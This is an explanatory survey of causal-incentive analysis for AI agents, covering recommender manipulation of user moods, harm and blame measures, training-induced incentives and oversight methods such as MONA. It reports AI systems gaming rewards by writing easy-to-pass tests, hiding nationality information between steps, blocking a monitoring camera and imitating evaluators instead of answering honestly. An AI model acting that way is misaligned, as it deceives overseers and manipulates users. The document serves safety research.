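| Add $10 | $110 | $0 |
| Cancel | $80 | $51 |

An assistant that cared enough about avoiding risk would cancel, depriving Alice of any larger gain. An impact measure based on her return would penalise the extra $10, even though she would welcome it. An assistant that cared enough about avoiding harm would make the trade.

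Harm depends on the affected person's utility, so an agent can cause harm that it has no use for. Suppose that being calm is worth 1 to a user and being agitated 0, with apolitical posts as the default. When the redesigned recommender shows political posts, it harms the half of users who are impressionable, so the expected harm is 0.5. The users' mood has no path to the recommender's utility, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on their mood and cannot intend to agitate them.

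An agent can cause harm even without an impact incentive. If calm users gave political posts 3.25 clicks, both kinds of post would have a predicted average of 4.2. Showing apolitical posts would be optimal and would match the default exactly, so there would be no impact incentive relative to that default. A recommender that happened to choose political posts would still harm half of its users.

An agent can also be to blame for an outcome it didn't intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner base an agent's degree of blame for an outcome on how much less likely another action would have made it, and they reduce the blame if that action would have cost the agent more. Political posts agitate 70% of users and apolitical ones 20%, so if both cost the recommender the same, its degree of blame for agitating a user with political posts is 0.5. By this measure, somebody who diverts a runaway trolley from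 five people towards one is fully to blame for that one person's death, even though they intended to save the five.

Comparing an outcome with a default can also miss harm. Suppose that users shown apolitical posts would have got bored, moved to a rival platform and become just as agitated there. The political posts then leave nobody worse off than the default, so the formula above gives zero harm. Causal accounts, which *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) surveys and develops, instead define harm by whether an action caused a state of affairs that is bad for the person. The recommender can still be the cause even if a rival would have done the same thing. Richens and colleagues reply that a formal causal analysis can resolve such cases within the counterfactual account, and they offer a version that counts harm along particular causal paths.

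*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines expected harm relative to an agent's internal model, which may differ from the real world. If an agent's model left out the effect of posts on mood, its expected harm of this kind would be zero, even if it agitated half its users.

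## Up to 2026: repeated decisions, wrong diagrams and trained systems

A missing path rules out an instrumental control incentive if the agent makes one decision and the diagram is correct. To predict behaviour from this, a designer must also assume that the agent is optimal for the utility the designer wrote down. A recommender that was trained in several stages and serves the same people every day may meet none of these conditions.

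### Today's side effect and tomorrow's response

Suppose that a recommender chooses a user's posts on two successive days, and that its utility on each day is that day's clicks. Clicks depend on the user's mood in the morning, as in these invented figures:

| Mood in the morning | Sport | News | Outrage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Agitated | 3 | 6 | 8 |

Everyone starts out calm. By the next morning, sport leaves calm users calm, news agitates half of them, and outrage posts agitate them all.

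On the first day the recommender shows everyone news, which gets the most clicks from calm users. On the second day it finds half of its users agitated and shows them outrage posts. It has no instrumental control incentive on mood on either day, because the second morning's mood comes too late to affect the first day's clicks and is already fixed when the recommender makes its second decision. But it changes mood as a side effect on the first day and responds to the change on the second. A recommender that maximised clicks over both days would do the same, because starting with news earns 5 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 11.5 clicks, while starting with sport earns 9 and outrage earns 10.

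The missing incentive matters if the first step towards agitation reduces clicks. Suppose calm users gave news only 3.5 clicks. The short-sighted recommender would show sport on both days, for 8 clicks, and everyone would stay calm. The recommender that maximised the two-day total would start with outrage posts, getting 2 fewer clicks on the first day but 4 more on the second.

Everitt and colleagues mention two ways to fit such a problem into a single-decision diagram. The first treats the choice of a whole policy as the decision. The second morning's mood then comes after the decision, so it can't have a response incentive, and the recommender's reaction to it becomes part of the policy. The second way fixes the rules for later decisions in advance and analyses only the decision that remains. Carey built on this second method in 2024.

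### Four versions of the incentive

Carey checks for an incentive at one decision by fixing a rule for each of the others. This leaves a model with a single decision, so the usual definition applies. The result can depend on the choice of rules.

His example is a lock that opens with the combination 9, 9. The agent enters one digit and then the other, and its utility is 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it doesn't. If the first digit is 9, the agent needs the second to be 9 as well, so it has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit. If the first digit is 8, the lock will stay shut whatever the agent enters next, so there is no incentive. Carey therefore defines four versions, where "A" stands for "all" and "E" for "exists":

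| Version | The incentive must be present for | Present on the lock's second digit? |
|---|---|---|
| A-pre-optimal | Every policy | No, because the first digit might be 8 |
| A-optimal | Every optimal policy | Yes |
| E-optimal | At least one optimal policy | Yes |
| E-pre-optimal | At least one policy | Yes |

An incentive of any type in the table implies the types below it, so proving that the last one is absent rules out all four.

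The optimal versions describe a fully trained agent, while the other two also cover agents that are still learning. Early in training, an agent might enter its first digit at random. A correct second digit would then be worth only 0.1 on average, because the first is right one time in ten, but it would be worth 1 once the agent had learned the first digit. A developer who measured the incentive early would underestimate how much the finished agent gains from controlling the second digit.

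To apply the graphical test to several decisions, the designer takes each decision in turn and treats the others as ordinary variables that might follow any rule. If no directed path runs from the chosen decision through X to a utility node, all four versions are absent at that decision.

### A path through the agent's next decision

The paths in this test can pass through the agent's own later decisions, so a fix that works when the agent makes one decision can fail when it makes two. Everitt and colleagues proposed a redesign that rewards a recommender for the clicks predicted from users' original preferences, which leaves no path from changed opinions to the reward.

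In an invented example, a streaming service shows each user a post and then recommends a film. Half of its users originally prefer comedy and half prefer drama. The service earns 1 if the film matches the original preference and 0 otherwise. It can't observe that preference, but it can observe the user's mood before it chooses the film. A bland post leaves everyone calm, while a post that mocks comedies angers comedy fans and leaves drama fans calm.

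After the bland post, the service can only guess, so it averages 0.5. After the mocking post, it can recommend comedies to angry users and dramas to calm ones, for an average of 1. The optimal policy is therefore to make half of its users angry to find out what they like.

Mood has no direct effect on the reward, but a path runs from the post through mood and the choice of film to the reward. If everyone had the mood that the bland post produces, the same rule for choosing films would give them all dramas, and the average would fall to 0.5. So the service has an instrumental control incentive on mood when it chooses the post.

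Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective would remove this incentive if mood were the delicate state, because its modified diagram has no arrow from posts to mood. Hiding users' moods from the service would also close the path, provided the service couldn't infer them from other evidence, such as angry comments.

### What passes from one period to the next

Many systems have no fixed number of decisions. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, describe such a system by drawing one period and adding a rule for which end-of-period values become the next period's starting values. They also add a discount variable, which sets how much the next period counts.

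For the two-day recommender, the one-period diagram has arrows from morning mood to clicks, from posts to clicks and from posts to evening mood. It has no path from posts through mood to clicks, because no arrow leaves evening mood. The path appears once the rule makes this evening's mood tomorrow's morning mood. If the discount variable is zero, the recommender's utility excludes tomorrow's clicks, so the incentive disappears again.

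A designer also has to work out which variables carry effects forward. In one of the paper's examples, a consumer decides how much to spend in each of two periods. In the simplest version, only savings connect the periods. In the next version, the consumer gets used to spending, so high spending in the first period makes a given amount of spending less satisfying in the second. Suppose, for example, that satisfaction is current spending minus half of the previous period's spending. A consumer who spends 60 in the second period then gets a satisfaction of 30 if they spent 60 in the first period, but 40 if they spent 40 in the first. A diagram that carried only savings forward would omit this effect, and so would miss the incentive to keep the habit low.

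Benthall and Lujan also make memory explicit. Standard models of decisions under uncertainty usually assume that the agent combines everything it has observed into a belief about the present. In their models, the agent remembers only what the diagram specifies, and in one example it gives up some reward to remember more accurately. The streaming service can use a user's mood only if it still has a record of it when it chooses the film. Such a record lies on the path to the reward, so the service can have an instrumental control incentive on its own memory too.

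The framework is for economic modelling and does not include a test for incentives. It is useful here because it shows the links between periods that such a test would have to follow.

### Two diagrams that fit the same data

All of these tests assume that the diagram's arrows are correct, but observing what happens under every available policy may not be enough to check them. An appendix by Everitt and colleagues gives an example in which the decision D is 0 or 1 and X always equals D. In the true model, the utility is X + D. An alternative model with utility 2D gives the same results under every policy, but its diagram has no arrow from X to the utility.

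For a recommender, D = 1 could mean showing political posts, and X = 1 could mean that the user is agitated:

| | True model, U = X + D | Alternative, U = 2D |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks from apolitical posts | 0 | 0 |
| Clicks from political posts | 2 | 2 |
| Clicks from political posts if the user stayed calm | 1 | 2 |
| Instrumental control incentive on agitation | Present | Absent |

A company could show either kind of post to millions of people without discovering which model is right. To find out, it would have to change agitation separately, for instance by calming users who had seen political posts. Both diagrams meet older definitions of a causal influence diagram, because each correctly shows which variables the decision affects, but the incentive also depends on how those variables affect one another.

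The direction of an arrow can matter even among variables that the agent cannot affect. In a second example from the appendix, Y determines X, and X contributes to the utility, so an agent would benefit from controlling Y. A diagram with the arrow reversed, so that X determines Y, fits the same data, but controlling Y no longer seems useful. The reversed diagram also wrongly rules out a response incentive on Y.

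Everitt and colleagues note that this is less of a problem for arrows that designers choose themselves, such as those into the reward. The danger is that designers leave out arrows elsewhere in the diagram.

### Missing and badly chosen variables

Some omissions from the diagram can make the test miss a response incentive. Suppose a recommender can see the battery level of a user's phone. Batteries run down during the day, and people click more in the evening. If the diagram leaves out the time of day, battery level appears to carry no information about clicks, so the test finds no response incentive on it, even though an optimal recommender may well react to it.

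The test for an instrumental control incentive still holds if the diagram omits a common cause that makes two variables move together, because the proof is based on tracing the decision's effects through the graph in each possible outcome. But the proof fails if the diagram omits a route by which the decision affects X or X affects the utility.

A designer can also choose the wrong variable. Suppose a diagram represents a user's politics by a single number, the average of their positions on tax and immigration. A recommender's posts move the user 4 points to the left on tax and 4 points to the right on immigration, and both changes make the user click more. The average stays the same, so the diagram correctly has no arrow from posts to the average, and the test correctly finds no incentive to control it, but the recommender still has an incentive to change both opinions.

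Some situations don't fit a fixed diagram. For example, a post might affect a user's mood only after the user has joined a particular group. A designer can draw every arrow that might exist, but the test will then rule out fewer incentives. Carey suggests that a tree of possible events would sometimes be a better model, although this would require new tests.

Carey points out that when other decision-makers can observe an agent's policy and respond to it, the policy may influence them by routes that a single-agent diagram does not show. For example, content creators watch what a recommender promotes and change what they produce, so the recommender could affect opinions through their choices even if its designers had blocked the effect of each individual post. Modelling the creators as rational agents could also rule out some incentives, since it would limit how they might behave.

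### Where the agent ends

People who agree on all the physical facts can still draw different diagrams if they disagree about which part of a system is the agent. In Christiano's Q-learning example, the incentive on the next state disappeared when only the part that selects the highest estimate counted as the agent.

Suppose the system's estimates are 8 for posts that agitate users and 5 for posts that don't. The part that selects posts picks the agitating ones. Changing how users react afterwards would not alter the estimate of 8, so this part gains nothing from their agitation. But the estimate is 8 only because agitated users clicked more in the past. It therefore reflects the system's earlier effects on people, which an analysis of the selecting part alone leaves out.

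Carey considers adding the estimate to the diagram as the decision of a second agent that tries to predict rewards accurately. This would not change which variables pass the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive. He also suggests that more basic assumptions about causal mechanisms might settle which variables are decisions, but someone would still have to choose which variables count as mechanisms.

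### An incentive that comes from the training procedure

In 2020, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike showed that this question matters in practice. They studied learning systems that change the distribution of their own future inputs, as a recommender does when it changes its users. They tested whether training can reveal an incentive to cause such changes even when a short-sighted objective seems to rule it out.

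One of their tests resembles a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own future self. In each round, the learner can cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns more in the current round, but cooperating raises the reward in the next one. The learner's objective counts only the current round's reward, so the learner should always defect.

Suppose that cooperating lowers the current round's reward by 1 and raises the next round's by 3. A learner that always cooperates then earns 3 − 1 = 2 per round after the first, while one that always defects earns 0. But a learner that maximises only the current round's reward does better by defecting, whatever happened in the previous round.

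Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method that trains several learners at once and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Under some settings, the learners came to cooperate. Each learner still updated on only the current reward, but the replacement step compared rewards collected over many rounds. Learners that happened to cooperate did better in that comparison, so the procedure copied them.

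The designers had analysed the wrong decision. The diagram for a learner choosing a move has no path from the move through the next round to the learner's utility, but the diagram for a procedure choosing which learners to keep has a path from each learner's policy through later rounds to the total reward. Both diagrams are correct, but only the second includes everything that shapes the final behaviour.

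The same thing could happen without any special algorithm. Suppose a company tests two versions of the two-day recommender, in the case where calm users give news 3.5 clicks. The first version shows sport on both days and gets 8 clicks per user. The second has a bug that makes it start with outrage posts, and it gets 10. If the company keeps whichever version gets more clicks, it will keep the one that agitates everybody, even though it trained both on a single day's clicks.

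Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning could also fail the test. This can happen, for example, because a learner that can't see the state tends to repeat its moves. Since its previous move was usually the same as its current one, it wrongly credits the current move with the previous move's benefit, and records a value of about 2 for cooperating and about 0 for defecting.

Context swapping, their remedy, made the learners pass the test, although it did not stop preferences from drifting in the 2022 recommender experiments.

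### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A purely short-sighted agent has limited use, because many tasks require actions whose benefits come later. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and other researchers at Google DeepMind tested a method meant to address this limitation, called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval).

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive many steps later. MONA gives it credit only for the reward at the same step, so the agent learns nothing from how its plan turns out. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action is likely to be in future.

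In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program, and the final reward depended on whether the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, the overseer judged the tests when the model wrote them, and the reward for the tests did not increase if the program later passed them, so the model did not learn to do this.

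The other two experiments had the same structure. In one, a language model reviewed loan applications in two steps, and the reward came from decisions biased by applicants' nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to pass hidden information about nationality from the first step to the second. In the other, an agent in a simple grid world could block a camera meant to monitor its work. MONA prevented the unwanted plan in both cases without anyone having to detect it during training.

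In a diagram of ordinary training, a path runs from the model's tests through the program's results to the reward for writing the tests. With MONA, that reward depends only on the overseer's approval, so there is no such path. The path would return if the overseer waited to see the results before approving. The problem that Krueger and colleagues found would also return if developers trained several models with MONA and kept the one with the best final results.

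MONA does not prevent tricks that succeed within a single step, such as persuading the overseer that a bad test is good. An action the overseer approves may also have harmful side effects. The agent's ability to plan depends on the overseer's foresight, so MONA may prevent good long-term plans as well as bad ones. The experiments with language models had only two steps each, far fewer than many current agents take.

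### Agents that learn a different goal

In these experiments, training rewarded something other than what the designers had assumed. A trained system can also pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded, if both goals led to the same behaviour during training. The CoinRun agent, for example, kept running to the right when the experimenters moved the coin.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal influence diagrams to study this problem for systems that answer questions. In their main example, an AI receives weather reports and has to say whether the sun was shining. Its developers can't observe the sunshine, so their feedback can't depend on it directly. They can reward only answers they judge correct.

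Two kinds of agent do equally well in such training, one that reports what it believes and one that predicts which answer the evaluators would accept. If the wind gauge later jams at zero and the evaluators still trust it, the first agent may work out from the other readings that it is windy, and say so, while the second will say there is no wind.

The paper proves that no training strategy that uses only feedback on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. It counts an agent as capable only if the agent chooses an optimal policy after any change in how the environment behaves. A training strategy that accepts any such agent may still produce one that imitates the evaluators. The theorem does not establish how likely this is, and it does not rule out honesty guarantees from strategies that use more than behaviour, such as inspecting the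 agent's internal workings.

The theorem concerns honesty, but the same ambiguity affects incentives. In Holtman's example, cats get more clicks than pandas at first, but people who click on one panda will click on every later one. Suppose designers train a recommender by offering each user a single link, so that nobody's opinion can change before the click. A recommender that maximises clicks based on original opinions and one that maximises actual clicks will both choose cats and receive identical training rewards.

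The first recommender still shows cats when the designers let it choose five posts in a row. The second switches to pandas, which earn more clicks over five posts, if it has learned elsewhere that they win people over. The designers' diagram correctly shows that the stated utility gives no incentive to change opinions, but the second recommender has a different goal.

Stating a reward in a prompt is an even less reliable way to give a language model a goal. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tested two models in 240 runs on 60 tasks, such as those a personal assistant might do. Adding language about incentives to the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded, but a system that changed the computing resources available for each task raised success on the hardest group from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Su uses "incentive" more broadly, for anything that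 makes an agent's resources or rewards depend on its performance. The result concerns success rates, so the prompts may have changed the models' behaviour in ways the experiment did not measure. It still gives designers a reason to check that a model responds to a stated reward before they draw a diagram with that reward as its utility.

### Carey's assessment

Carey thought the theory had succeeded in organising problems that researchers had treated separately, but had only partly succeeded in producing safer systems. By 2024, the main practical applications were the behavioural test for intention on language models and the path-specific objective in a toy recommender. Other researchers had proposed using incentives to measure manipulation or to audit systems for safety.

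He gives several reasons why there were so few. To use a path-specific objective, designers need to know either how the agent believes it can manipulate people or how people's preferences would develop naturally. Most advanced systems don't contain an explicit causal model that designers could consult, and data about users can be expensive. A redesigned system may also perform worse than the less safe original.

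A 2024 theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt implies that an agent must have learned its environment's causal structure if it performs well under a sufficiently wide range of changes to that environment. Designers might then be able to use what the agent has learned instead of drawing the diagram themselves. But Carey notes that real systems can't cope with every change, so they may have learned only part of the structure. Even if they have learned it, it may be spread across millions of numerical weights. He recommends testing whether advanced agents contain causal models, as researchers had begun to do with systems that play chess and Othello, and finding ways to extract them.

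The graphical tests would still not measure how strong an incentive is. No one knows how often an incentive is present when a diagram admits it, either. Carey suggests that researchers might settle that question with an argument like Meek's about d-separation. Designers with plenty of experimental data may not need the tests, because they could measure some kinds of safety and fairness directly.

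Measuring strength again raises the problem with nested potential responses, which combine what happens under two incompatible decisions. The 2024 theorem suggests that capable agents can predict the results of interventions, but not that they can answer questions about the outcomes of two incompatible decisions at once. Carey concludes that researchers will need extra independence assumptions or new definitions that are easier to test. He also advises starting from a specific safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing more concepts and then looking for uses.
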